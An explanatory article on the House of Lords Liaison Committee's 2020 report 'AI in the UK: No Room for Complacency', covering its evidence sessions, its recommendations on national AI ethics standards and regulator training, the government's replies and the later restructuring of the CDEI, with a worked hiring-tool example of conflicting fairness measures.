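# The Lords Liaison Committee's 2020 report "No Room for Complacency" on AI ethics, standards and regulation

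## What is the report, and how was it made?

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* is a short report on artificial intelligence policy by the Liaison Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee published it on 18 December 2020 as HL Paper 196, its 7th Report of Session 2019–21. The committee normally oversees the House's other select committees, which are cross-party groups of members that hold inquiries. It wrote this report to follow up a longer Lords report from April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, and see what the government had done about it.

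The report's main message was that people working on AI policy now broadly agreed on the ethics, and that the government should turn to applying those ethics to the systems that companies and public bodies build and use. The committee also complained about coordination. It credited ministers with setting up plenty of advisory bodies, but wanted somebody at the top of government to direct the whole effort. The House of Lords announcement released with the report, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), lists these two points as the main conclusions.

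The report has seventeen numbered conclusions and recommendations, in two chapters. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) reprinted all seventeen in its formal reply, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). "Living with artificial intelligence" covers public understanding and data, ethics, jobs, and regulation, and in it the committee asked for national ethical standards and training for regulators. "Leading on artificial intelligence" covers the organisation of government, a new military AI centre, and the UK's standing abroad. In discussing the military centre, the committee also asked the UK to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with its partners'.

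Several recommendations had little to do with standards or regulation. The committee wanted the government to actively explain how AI uses people's data, and to speed up work on data trusts, independent bodies that look after data on behalf of others. It asked the AI Council, a group of outside advisers, to identify the industries most at risk and the skills gaps in them. It also wanted a training scheme for people who would have to work alongside AI, and a Cabinet committee whose first task would be a five-year AI strategy. Finally, it told the government to appoint a Chief Data Officer at once. According to a summary of the report by the law firm CMS, *AI in the UK*, ministers had listed the post as a priority in 2017 but then taken no steps to fill it.

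### Why the Lords went back to a 2018 inquiry

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to examine what advances in the technology would mean for the economy, ethics and society. The committee's report, *AI in the UK*, is dated 16 April 2018. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired the committee. One of its members was the Bishop of Oxford, who sits in the Lords as a Church of England bishop. Clement-Jones later credited him with the idea of a set of ethical principles for AI.

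There were ten principles at first, and the committee cut them to five. The Bishop went through them again in a Lords debate four years later, which Hansard (2022), the official record of Parliament, reports in full. In substance they are:

1. AI development should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness.
3. Nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
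4. All citizens have the right to an education that lets them flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside AI.
5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

A committee of this kind, which the Lords call a special inquiry committee, ceases to exist once it has agreed its report. The government replies and the House holds a debate, but no specialist committee is left to check whether ministers did what they said they would. The Liaison Committee used to follow up by letter. In July 2019, at the end of an eighteen-month review of the Lords committees, it proposed a stronger process for selected cases, in which it would hold a few evidence sessions on a former committee's recommendations and then publish its own report. The AI inquiry was the first to be followed up this way, as Wired-Gov's *No room for government complacency on artificial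 intelligence* (2020) notes.

### The public bodies involved

Four official bodies come up again and again in the report, and in 2020 most of them were young.

The **Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation** (CDEI) advised the government and regulators on the uses of data and AI. Its terms of reference included finding gaps in regulation. In June 2020 it published the "AI Barometer", a survey of opportunities, risks and possible regulatory gaps in five sectors, including criminal justice and energy. The CDEI could make recommendations but had no power to enforce them, and no Act of Parliament guaranteed its existence.

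The **Information Commissioner's Office** (ICO) is the UK's statutory data protection regulator. It had no special remit for AI, but most of the AI uses that worried people in 2020 involved personal data and so fell under its authority. It had already issued guidance on explaining AI decisions and auditing AI systems.

The **Office for AI**, a joint unit of DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, was responsible for coordinating AI policy across government. It was also the secretariat for the **AI Council**, a non-statutory committee of independent experts who advised ministers and encouraged businesses to adopt AI. A government-commissioned review had proposed such a council in 2017, but ministers did not announce its members until May 2019. According to CMS, the Liaison Committee could not understand the delay.

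Two research institutes also appear often. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had written the government's guide to AI ethics in the public sector. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which is independent of government, studies how data and AI affect society.

### The evidence

The inquiry began with a letter of 30 January 2020, in which Lord McFall, who chaired the Liaison Committee, sent the government a long list of questions about the 2018 recommendations. The pandemic began soon after, and the science minister, Amanda Solloway, did not reply until 14 August (Solloway, 2020). She wrote thoroughly about programmes and funding, including apprenticeship transfers, broadband coverage and the digitisation of doctors' records, but much less about whether the new AI bodies were any good. She thought it "too early to make an assessment" of the CDEI. She reported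 that the AI Council had held one formal meeting, in September 2019, and one informal meeting that December, though elsewhere in the letter she mentions another in March 2020.

The letter also contains at least one probable mistake. Solloway told the committee that the CDEI had published its report on algorithmic bias in early April, but in October the CDEI's chair was still describing the bias work as under way, and in February 2021 DCMS called the report recent. Mistakes like this are a reason not to rely on letters alone, and the new procedure allowed the committee to question people directly.

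The House of Lords Liaison Committee met over Zoom on a single morning, 14 October 2020. *Liaison Committee Meeting on Tuesday 14 October 2020 at 9.15am* (2020), the formal record, lists three panels.

| Start | Theme | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 am | Present and predicted impact of AI | Professor Dame Wendy Hall, computer scientist, University of Southampton; Professor Michael Wooldridge, computer scientist, University of Oxford, and AI programme director at the Alan Turing Institute; Dr Daniel Susskind, economist, Balliol College, Oxford |
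| 10.15 am | AI in practice: ethics, governance and regulation | Simon McDougall, Deputy Information Commissioner at the ICO; Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute; Roger Taylor, chair of the CDEI |
| 11 am | Government AI policy | Amanda Solloway MP, science minister; Caroline Dinenage MP, digital and culture minister; Lorna Gratton, director of digital and technology policy at DCMS |

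Five members of the old AI committee joined the Liaison Committee for the hearings, and McFall handed the questioning over to Clement-Jones. The inquiry does not seem to have invited written submissions. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, the official list of the inquiry's papers, includes only the transcripts, the two letters, the members' declarations of interest, the report and the government's reply.

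Nine witnesses in a morning is not much, and they came from a small circle. Two were ministers and a third was their official. Taylor chaired a body that the government had created. Hall had co-written the 2017 review that proposed the AI Council, and she told the committee in the first session, whose transcript is the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that she now chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, which made her the chair of Kind's own organisation. Much of that session was friendly agreement. "Assume that I agree with everything Wendy says," Wooldridge remarked at one point. (They did differ over jobs, where Susskind was the more worried about automation.)

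Evidence of this kind is enough to show the government's position, because ministers stated it on the record. It also gives decent support to the committee's claim that the debate over principles was largely over, at least among people who worked on AI policy. Kind said that organisations had published about 100 ethical codes and guidelines since 2017, and that there was now general consensus on the principles. McDougall, on the same panel, also thought it was time to move from theory to application. Both remarks are in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020).

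No company that built or sold AI gave evidence, nor did anyone harmed by an automated decision. The only regulator to do so was the ICO, which knew the subject better than most. The committee therefore could not learn from its nine witnesses how AI developers behaved when not under scrutiny, or how well regulators outside data protection were coping. It could draw on the extensive evidence from the 2018 inquiry, but by December 2020 that was about three years old. CMS complained that it was "not entirely clear" from the report why the committee had ruled out a single AI law for every sector. With so few witnesses, the committee's firmer statements on regulation are best read as the judgement of experienced legislators, with some expert support, rather than as findings.

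### Declared interests

Parliament published the members' interests the day before the hearings, and three of the questioners repeated theirs aloud. Clement-Jones was a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper and an independent consultant to the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on AI, which was then studying whether Europe needed new legal rules for AI. He also chaired the council of Queen Mary University and the board of Ombudsman Services. Lord Hollick was a director of the industrial company Honeywell International, chaired the advisory board of a publicly funded AI project at the University of Bath, and sat on an advisory board at the Royal Society.

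The Bishop of Oxford's interests are the most relevant to the report's contents. He sat on the board of the CDEI and was doing some work with the Ada Lovelace Institute while questioning the CDEI's chair and the institute's director. The committee later recommended giving the CDEI a bigger role, writing the national standards.

It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the Bishop declared both roles and the 2018 committee had already wanted the CDEI to write an ethical code for AI before the centre was operating. According to the record of the October meeting, the five former members attended only for the oral evidence, and the report is formally the Liaison Committee's. In practice, the separation between the two committees was less clear. Clement-Jones later spoke of "our follow-up report", and DCMS addressed its reply to him and attributed the report to the Select Committee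 on Artificial Intelligence, which had ceased to exist almost three years earlier.

### What a Lords recommendation can do

A Lords committee can only advise the government. Any influence its recommendations have comes from the fact that ministers must answer them in writing and then defend the answer in a debate.

The government's written response to *No Room for Complacency* came a little over nine weeks after the report, as Command Paper 390, a document formally presented to Parliament by ministers. The cover is dated 24 February 2021, but Parliament's own list gives 22 February. Dinenage and Solloway, who had both given evidence, signed it. The response goes through the recommendations in order, and ministers neither accepted nor refused most of them. When the committee asked for a Chief Data Officer, DCMS named three people whom the government had just appointed to senior digital jobs,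 none with that title, and said that they were reviewing the whole digital and data programme. DCMS answered the recommendation for a Cabinet committee by saying only that the government was considering a national AI strategy, which would include questions of governance. Ministers later published such a strategy but did not create the committee.

Before the hearings, the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2020) had promised a debate in the chamber. It took place on 25 May 2022, seventeen months after the report, but in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main chamber and where members speak but do not vote. Clement-Jones moved that the committee "takes note" of the report, a motion that lets peers press a minister without committing anyone to anything. He grouped the report's main conclusions under five headings and judged the evidence of success "clearly mixed". Lord Parkinson of Whitley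 Bay, replying for the government, agreed that there was "still a huge amount more to do", according to Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022). Parliament lists the same day as the end of the inquiry.

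## Why did the committee want national AI ethics standards, and were they written?

The committee wanted national standards because companies and professional bodies were each writing their own rules for ethical AI, and nobody could hold them to those rules. The government never agreed to the plan, and the CDEI never published the standards. Officials did produce other work, including a transparency standard for the public sector and a programme to encourage independent checks on AI systems. Some of this work is useful, but it serves a different purpose from the national standards.

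### Recommendations 32 to 34

The committee numbered its recommendations by paragraph, so the report has a recommendation 34 even though it makes only seventeen recommendations. The three on ethics, as reprinted by DCMS, begin with a general claim and end with a specific request.

Recommendation 32 contains the report's main message, that the conversation should move from "what are the ethics" to how to instil them in real systems. In recommendation 33, the committee told the government to lead on putting ethics into practice and the CDEI to lead those conversations at home and abroad. In recommendation 34, it said the CDEI should write national standards in two parts. One framework would cover how developers build AI ethically, and would deal with prejudice and bias. The other would cover how policymakers and businesses use it.

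The House of Lords Liaison Committee said it wanted two frameworks, one for developing AI and one for using it, because the risks and considerations differ at each stage. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist, had given the committee the example of a system in Durham for judging whether police should hold people in custody overnight. He worried that officers would start to rely on such a system because it seemed to make the right decisions, and would stop using their own judgement. A developer could do everything right and still not prevent that. The committee expected the standards to make things clearer for consumers too, but neither framework was about what consumers do.

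In its summary, CMS mistakenly wrote that recommendation 34 called for the CDEI to publish "international standards". The word in DCMS's reprint is "national", which matches CMS's own heading and Computer Weekly's news report, *Government can't be complacent with AI, says Lords report*. The mistake is easy to make because the Lords had hoped all along that other countries would copy the British rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the 2018 report, the original committee wanted its AI code adopted both nationally and internationally.

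### The case against leaving it to companies

The idea began with a cross-sector code of conduct for public bodies and private companies. In 2018 the Select Committee asked the CDEI to draw up the code "with a degree of urgency", with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute. The technology news site Silicon UK quoted the committee's reasoning at the time that a framework would give clarity in the short term and could underpin regulation later if that proved necessary.

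More than two years later there was no such code. Companies and organisations had written many of their own, but the Liaison Committee thought that relying on these alone risked a lack of uniformity and enforceability. According to CMS, the committee also did not think the government's guidance for the public sector could serve as the foundation of a countrywide framework that developers could apply and the public could understand.

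The witnesses supported some parts of this argument more than others. Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that self-regulation and internal ethics processes had not kept up. Members of the public had repeatedly told her institute that their trust depended on oversight of the technology from outside the organisation. She complained that developers were "beta testing" products on the public. She wanted some kind of check before release but did not want to rush into legislation. Her example of good practice was the West Midlands Police ethics committee, which includes lay members.

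Kind gave strong evidence that self-regulation is weak, but it less clearly supports publishing standards, because her interviewees wanted an overseer and published standards don't provide one.

Wendy Hall was more willing to trust companies. "We have to self-regulate," she said, because the government could not do everything. But she thought a promise to use AI for good was "quite meaningless" as a guide to what would happen, and she wanted simple frameworks and audits that large and small firms could apply to their algorithms and data. Daniel Susskind also asked for practical guidance, because companies do not necessarily hire their best computer scientists for their moral reasoning. Simon McDougall of the ICO compared AI with cybersecurity. Most of the breaches his office dealt with came from basic errors such as unpatched servers, and he suspected that some of the worst AI failures would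 also come from missing basic steps, in which case even a fairly simple standard could help.

Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, thought the main difficulty was applying existing law. He saw a few real gaps, such as social media, but much more often laws existed and "nobody quite knows how to apply them" to AI. He also warned against any scheme in which owners assume all is well once their system passes a test, because organisations have to keep monitoring how their systems behave.

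Ministers were less concerned. Lord Hollick asked them whether the country needed an ethical framework for government, industry and academia, and whether it should be set in law. Caroline Dinenage told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the legal instruments were "sufficient for now". She cited data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their decisions affect groups such as women or disabled people.

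Dinenage and Taylor could both be right, because a country can have enough law while a hospital manager or a recruiter has no idea what it requires of an algorithm. The problem also extended beyond business. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics in public office, had reviewed AI in the public sector that February. According to its *AI follow up report*, it had concluded that AI posed a challenge to openness, accountability and objectivity in particular.

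The committee's case still has a gap. It objected that nobody could enforce company codes, but its recommendation 34 proposed standards without saying who would enforce them, and the CDEI had no power to do so.

### What a standard would have to settle: a hiring tool

Kind told the committee that there were many ways to define fairness. She pointed to that summer's A-level results, when an algorithm helped set grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. A hypothetical hiring tool with round numbers makes the difficulty easier to see.

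Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a company, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are suitable. The company uses software to choose whom to interview. For both sexes, the software picks 80% of the suitable applicants and, by mistake, 20% of the unsuitable ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Suitable applicants interviewed | 40 | 20 |
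| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 10 | 15 |
| Total interviewed | 50 | 35 |
| Share of interviewees who are suitable | 80% | 57% |

The tool is fair by one definition, because a suitable woman has the same chance of an interview as a suitable man. It is unfair by another, because half the men get interviews and only 35% of the women do. It is unreliable for women by a third, because a woman who gets an interview is much less likely to be suitable than a man who does.

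The company cannot correct this just by interviewing 50 women. Only five suitable women remain, so at least ten of the fifteen extra interviews would go to unsuitable women. A third of all unsuitable women would then get an interview, compared with a fifth of unsuitable men, and men could reasonably object.

The conflict would arise with other numbers too. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of suitable people the tool selects and *f* the share of unsuitable people it selects. The proportion of the group that gets an interview is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, their interview rates can be equal only if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool is no better than a lottery.

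Taylor described the same problem to the committee. He said that an organisation will "definitely" find that its algorithm fails some measure of bias, and that it has to be open about how it chose between measures. A useful standard would therefore have to specify who chooses the measure and what they must publish about the others. It would also have to address how people were judged "suitable". If the developer relied on appraisals by managers who had undervalued women, the true number of suitable women may be well above 25, which would make the table wrong whichever measure is chosen.

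The example also gives a better reason for two frameworks than the short one in recommendation 34. The developer can measure *t* and *f* before selling the tool, but *p* depends on who applies to each employer. At a second company, where 40 of the 100 female applicants are suitable, the same software would select 44 women, and the gap between men and women would fall from fifteen interviews to six. The developer therefore cannot certify in advance that the results will be fair, and the employer has to keep checking its own figures.

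One objection is that any standard precise enough to help will be wrong for some industries. Equal selection rates might make sense in recruitment, but they would be wrong in a cancer clinic if the disease is more common in one group than another. Lorna Gratton, the DCMS official, made a similar argument for the government, telling the committee that sectors were best placed to identify the regulation they needed.

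The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that a national standard can set the procedure and leave the choice of measure to each sector. It could require every developer and user to name the measure they chose, explain why, report the results by group and test again after launch. Hall's simple audits and the monitoring Taylor insisted on would both fit into such a scheme. This answers the charge reasonably well, but a company could still choose the measure that makes it look best and document that choice thoroughly. To prevent this, somebody must have the power to reject the choice, and the committee was relying on the sector regulators to judge whether firms were complying with ethical rules.

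Lord Clement-Jones went further in the 2022 debate. According to Hansard, he said that "some horizontality", meaning common rules across government, business and society, was needed, particularly for accountability and transparency. He also wanted regulation to include standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring.

### The government's answer

DCMS answered all three recommendations in three paragraphs, and the word "standards" does not appear in them.

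The government began its reply by listing existing guidance, the Data Ethics Framework and a guide to using AI in the public sector. This was odd, because the committee had just said that public-sector guidance was not enough. The UK government's catalogue of guidance, *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape*, describes the framework as guidance for people who work with data in the public sector, so it was not aimed at a company building a hiring tool for other companies.

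DCMS then promised that the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's shared online services, would "explore" a way to make the public sector's use of algorithms more transparent. It said ministers were still considering what the CDEI should do. They had in mind monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but not writing national standards. DCMS also mentioned the CDEI's new report on bias in algorithmic decisions and said the government would respond in due course.

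No minister rejected the standards, either when the government replied or in the 2022 debate. But in its reply, the government did not commit to writing them, set a deadline or suggest anyone else to write them.

### What officials published instead

The promise to explore transparency did lead to a standard for recording the algorithmic tools that public bodies use, which the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office and the CDEI published in November 2021. An official fills in a form explaining what the tool does and why the organisation has it, and the government publishes the completed form.

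Clement-Jones welcomed this with reservations. In May 2022 he told peers that there seemed to be "no central and local government compliance mechanism" and little sign of a public register, and he called the Home Office "a law unto itself". He had a similar complaint about the government's guidelines for buying AI, which he could not find reflected in the Procurement Bill then before Parliament. Ministers dealt with part of the first complaint in February 2024, when they said that central government departments would have to use the transparency standard. However, the standard only requires a department to describe its tool accurately, so a department can comply fully even if the tool is unfair.

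For the private sector, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) put most of its effort into AI assurance, which means checking and certifying that AI systems behave as their makers claim. In December 2021 it published a roadmap for building a market in assurance services. By September 2023, according to its advisory board's minutes, staff were preparing a simplified introduction to assurance and a second edition of a collection of assurance techniques, and were updating guidance on AI in recruitment. The board praised this work, which was close to the practical help that Hall and Susskind had asked for.

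In May 2022, Clement-Jones described the AI Standards Hub as recently created. It is a joint effort by the Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the government, according to Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023). The Hub helps people find, understand and contribute to the technical standards that expert bodies write, but it was not given the task of writing the committee's two frameworks.

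Assurance has remained government policy under several ministers. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over digital policy from DCMS in 2023, published a plan for independent checks, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It covers the obstacles to a trustworthy assurance market and what the government might do to raise the market's quality. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government launched an AI assurance consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing.

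These measures partly provide the outside scrutiny that Kind wanted, but auditors need an agreed standard to judge against. Without a national standard for fair hiring tools, two honest auditors can examine the tool in the table and reach opposite verdicts, and the developer can hire the one more likely to approve it. Assurance would have worked well alongside the committee's standards, but it is a weaker replacement for them.

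Ministers have moved closer to the committee on the general principle. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the country could not "rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He pointed to the more than 100 technical specialists at the AI Security Institute, a government body that independently tests the most advanced systems. His examples were fraud, cyberattacks and AI agents acting beyond their instructions, so the statement does not commit ministers to ethical standards for ordinary recruitment software.

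### What became of the CDEI

The committee had given the job to the CDEI, whose future was uncertain. The centre's supporters had wanted from the start to put it on a statutory footing, with its existence and powers set out in an Act of Parliament. According to Research Professional News, Taylor told MPs in February 2019 that he hoped this would be addressed early in 2020, since Parliament had little time for new legislation before then. He was still arguing for it a year later at a meeting in Parliament, where he called the centre a "meta-regulator" (Policy Connect, 2020).

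The Committee on Standards in Public Life agreed with him that month, but recommended that the government first clarify what the CDEI was for and then make it independent by statute (reproduced in Evans, *Lord Evans to Minister for AI*). Ministers would not commit to this. In a written answer in July, the DCMS minister Whittingdale said only that a review of the centre's functions would inform decisions about its status (Whittingdale, 2020, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*).

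The Liaison Committee's formal recommendations, which ministers had to answer, did not include a statutory footing for the CDEI, although Clement-Jones told peers in 2022 that the committee had "urged" one. The proposal does not appear in recommendations 32 to 34, or in those on regulation or on coordinating the government's advisory bodies. CMS reports a remark by the committee that the CDEI needed to be able to work effectively and independently, but credits the explicit call for a statute to the Committee on Standards in Public Life. Clement-Jones may have been remembering the general sense of his committee's discussion, or Hollick's question to Dinenage about giving legal force to an ethical framework.

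The government settled the centre's status in September 2021, when Whittingdale (2021), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, said that it was adequate and that the government was "not planning" to change it. Nor would the centre report to Parliament separately from DCMS. Its main role would now be to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice, with a focus on current priorities. Whittingdale did want it to turn ideas such as transparency and accountability into working methods, which sounds much like recommendation 33, except that the centre would be working for the government. A later ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament described it as "a team of civil servants" with an expert advisory board, whose projects included helping the Ministry of Defence with ethical principles for AI. Such a team can give good advice, but it is badly placed to set standards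 that bind its own ministers.

The terms of the centre's board members ended in September 2023, and the government did not replace them. Camrose (2023), the minister then responsible, said in an answer titled *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* that the centre would draw on a broader pool of experts from across DSIT. The news site The Record reported that the government had disbanded the board without a public announcement, weeks before hosting an international summit on AI safety.

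In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name. Its department, DSIT, said the new name more accurately reflected the unit's mission. In an update on the recommendations of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, DSIT said that the unit's main role was to develop tools and techniques for responsible adoption, and that other teams were now responsible for supporting and checking on regulators.

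The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), announced that DSIT had divided the unit's staff among three teams in January 2025. The staff working on algorithmic transparency and the public sector joined the Government Digital Service, the assurance specialists joined a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the researchers on public attitudes joined a team working on digital inclusion. Murray's ministerial answer that October, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), confirmed the split. Ministers could rename the CDEI and break it up without an Act of Parliament because it had never gained a statutory footing.

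The government reorganised departments again in 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the Government Digital Service moved to an expanded DCMS, the department that had answered the Lords in 2021. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the change because the new AI minister would have responsibilities in two departments, but the Government Digital Service would be in neither.

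## Did the committee think existing regulators could handle AI, and have they been equipped to?

The committee thought existing regulators could handle AI if they received training, and it gave the job of training them mainly to the ICO. There is no public sign that the ICO delivered the training course. Regulators have since gained a cooperation forum, a set of principles and a little money. But in early December 2026 the UK still had no general AI law, and another parliamentary committee had concluded that the country needed one.

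### Recommendations 60 and 61

In Recommendation 60, as DCMS reprinted it, the committee said the challenges of AI "cannot currently be tackled by cross-cutting regulation", meaning one set of rules for every industry. The committee thought sector regulators were better placed to find gaps in the rules and to apply what they learned about AI to their own industries. The CDEI, the Office for AI and the ICO would help by explaining the risks and training the regulators' staff.

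In recommendation 61, the committee said the ICO must develop a training course on the ethical use of public data and AI systems, with help from the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute. The course should enable regulators to evaluate risks, judge whether firms were complying with ethical rules and advise their sectors. The Office for AI was to monitor how many regulators took it. The committee wanted the course running by July 2021, seven months after its report.

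This plan is based on the assumption that regulators mainly lacked knowledge. Inspectors can learn from a course what to ask about an algorithm, but they would still need the legal power to get an answer and the money to hire someone who can check it.

### The case against a single AI law

The position dates from 2018, when the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". A law firm's summary on JD Supra gives three reasons: AI was developing quickly, regulation might hold back innovation, and rules that suited everybody would be hard to design.

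The committee's witnesses had disagreed about whether AI needed new regulation, the Law Gazette reported at the time. The Law Society thought AI was still in its infancy and preferred to wait and see whether there were genuine gaps. Kemp Little, a technology law firm, warned that very specific legislation can be almost out of date by the time Parliament passes it. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action to stop AI from perpetuating injustice. The committee sided with the lawyers. "We don't think a special AI regulator is the way forward," Clement-Jones told AI Business in an interview.

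Kemp Little's warning is a good argument against detailed rules, but a short law setting out general duties and leaving the detail to codes of practice would go out of date more slowly. The difficulty of suiting everybody is a stronger objection, but it hardly applies to some possible duties, such as telling people that software has assessed them.

The Liaison Committee did not work through these arguments again in 2020, and the CMS lawyers' complaint that its reasons were unclear is fair. *UK House of Lords AI Report*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, interprets the 2020 report as endorsing the 2018 position while raising "significant concerns" about gaps, including in the law on facial recognition and on social media companies' use of AI. The committee also ruled out cross-cutting rules without examining the most prominent attempt to write them, the European Parliament's proposals for AI regulation,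 adopted that October. CMS noted that the committee had not mentioned these proposals.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life had also decided, in its February 2020 review, that the UK did not need a specific AI regulator. According to a copy of its report published as *UK AI and Public Standards* (2021), it thought that all regulators must adapt to the challenges AI posed in their own sectors, but that there was an "urgent need" for practical guidance and enforceable regulation on transparency and data bias. It wanted the CDEI to become a centre for regulatory assurance that would assist regulators.

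On this last point, the Standards Committee's proposal was better because a permanent centre can answer new questions as they come up. A course written for July 2021 would have needed a thorough revision after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### What the witnesses said about gaps

Clement-Jones asked Simon McDougall of the ICO whether his office needed a wider remit that explicitly included AI. McDougall told the committee that this would be "challenging right now", because it was hard to define what a wider remit would mean. Data protection law, he said, already covered most of the difficult cases. He listed tools the law gave him, including compulsory risk assessments and rules on automated decisions, and did not feel there was "a really big gap".

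Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave an example that counts against his view. The Court of Appeal had recently ruled that the legal framework for facial recognition was insufficient, even though scanning people's faces plainly uses personal data. Data protection law can apply to a technology and still leave important questions open, such as where the police may use it and whom they may look for. Kind's other example was online platforms, where the ICO dealt with some of the risks and the competition regulator with others. She said the two were willing to work together, but wondered whether the country needed a framework for looking at platforms as a whole.

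She did not want to rush into new laws. She suggested a "circuit breaker", a way to check that a technology was ready before anyone used it on the general public. Researchers could experiment freely until then. A sector regulator with enough legal power could run such a check, so her proposal is compatible with recommendation 60, but the committee did not include it.

Roger Taylor of the CDEI came closest to the committee's eventual position. He thought the UK had a good legal framework and strong regulators, but that the regulators varied a great deal and needed to "upskill". He named the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority as making progress, but said there was "much more to do" in other areas.

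When Clement-Jones asked which uses of AI might be early candidates for new regulation, Lorna Gratton of DCMS, a government witness, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that she did not have "specific thoughts on that". She repeated the government's view that sectors knew best, and added that their regulators could get help from the centre. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the centre also has to identify problems that belong to no sector.

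Ministers could draw on the AI Barometer, a survey the CDEI had prepared with regulators, industry and civil society groups. It covered five sectors: finance, energy and other utilities, criminal justice, health and care, and online services such as social media. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, told the committee that one of its findings was concern about businesses' lack of transparency over decision-making tools. According to CMS, the Liaison Committee thought policymakers could use the Barometer to judge where they needed new rules. But because the CDEI organised the survey by sector, it was less suited to finding problems common to all sectors, and it did not cover recruitment.

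### A hiring tool without a regulator of its own

The hypothetical hiring tool described earlier selects 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women. Suppose its developer sells it to a bank, a hospital and a supermarket chain.

The strength of the committee's model is that staff at the bank's and the hospital's sector regulators would know far more than a general AI inspector about software for approving loans or managing patients. But neither regulator specialises in recruitment, and no sector regulator oversees how the supermarket hires its staff.

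Two regulators that work across all sectors fill part of the gap. The ICO can ask whether the employers told applicants how their data would be used, assessed the risks and followed the rules on automated decisions. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, can ask whether the employers can justify the difference between men and women. A rejected applicant can also go to an employment tribunal, but she would have to suspect the software when she knows only that she was not invited to an interview.

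The employers may not notice anything either. Suppose fifty of them use the tool, and each has 20 male and 20 female applicants.

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical employer | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 |
| All fifty employers | 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 150 |

A single employer has little reason to worry about a gap of three. Even if the software gave men and women the same chance of an interview, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more, in either direction, about four times in ten. But luck cannot plausibly explain a gap of 150 across all fifty employers. That gap may still be lawful if the employers can justify it, but nobody can ask them to do so until someone has seen it. Only the developer, or a regulator entitled to collect figures from all fifty employers, can see it.

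With good training, officials at the ICO or the equality commission would have known to ask for the combined figures. But training would not have settled which of them should take the lead, or what the law should require of a developer that does not itself reject applicants.

### The course that was due in July 2021

DCMS answered both recommendations together in February 2021, mostly by describing groups of regulators. The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom had formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to coordinate their work on digital markets. A larger Regulators and AI working group, with 32 regulators and other organisations as members, would set up a subgroup chaired by the ICO to identify gaps, consider training needs and make recommendations.

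DCMS wrote that this "may result in" a training course, but nobody would decide until the group had consulted regulators about what they needed. The government did not mention the July deadline, which was then five months away. The committee had wanted the Office for AI to monitor take-up, but DCMS expected regulators to report their own take-up to the working group. The rest of the answer was about online harms, which neither recommendation had raised. Ministers could not order the ICO to teach a course, because it is independent of them, but they could have supported the deadline or offered to pay.

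When Clement-Jones reviewed the government's progress in the Lords in May 2022, he did not mention a course. He did welcome the forum, which the Financial Conduct Authority had joined by then. According to Hansard, he thought its four members had "made great strides" in learning to audit algorithms. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was less impressed. It called the forum "a small step", as the law firm Wiggin noted in *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes follow-up report*, and wanted better processes for handling gaps and overlaps between regulators.

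The forum is useful, but it does not make up for the missing course. Two of its four members are the regulators Taylor had singled out for already making progress. The Equality and Human Rights Commission is not a member, so a forum discussion of the hiring tool could include only one of the two obvious regulators.

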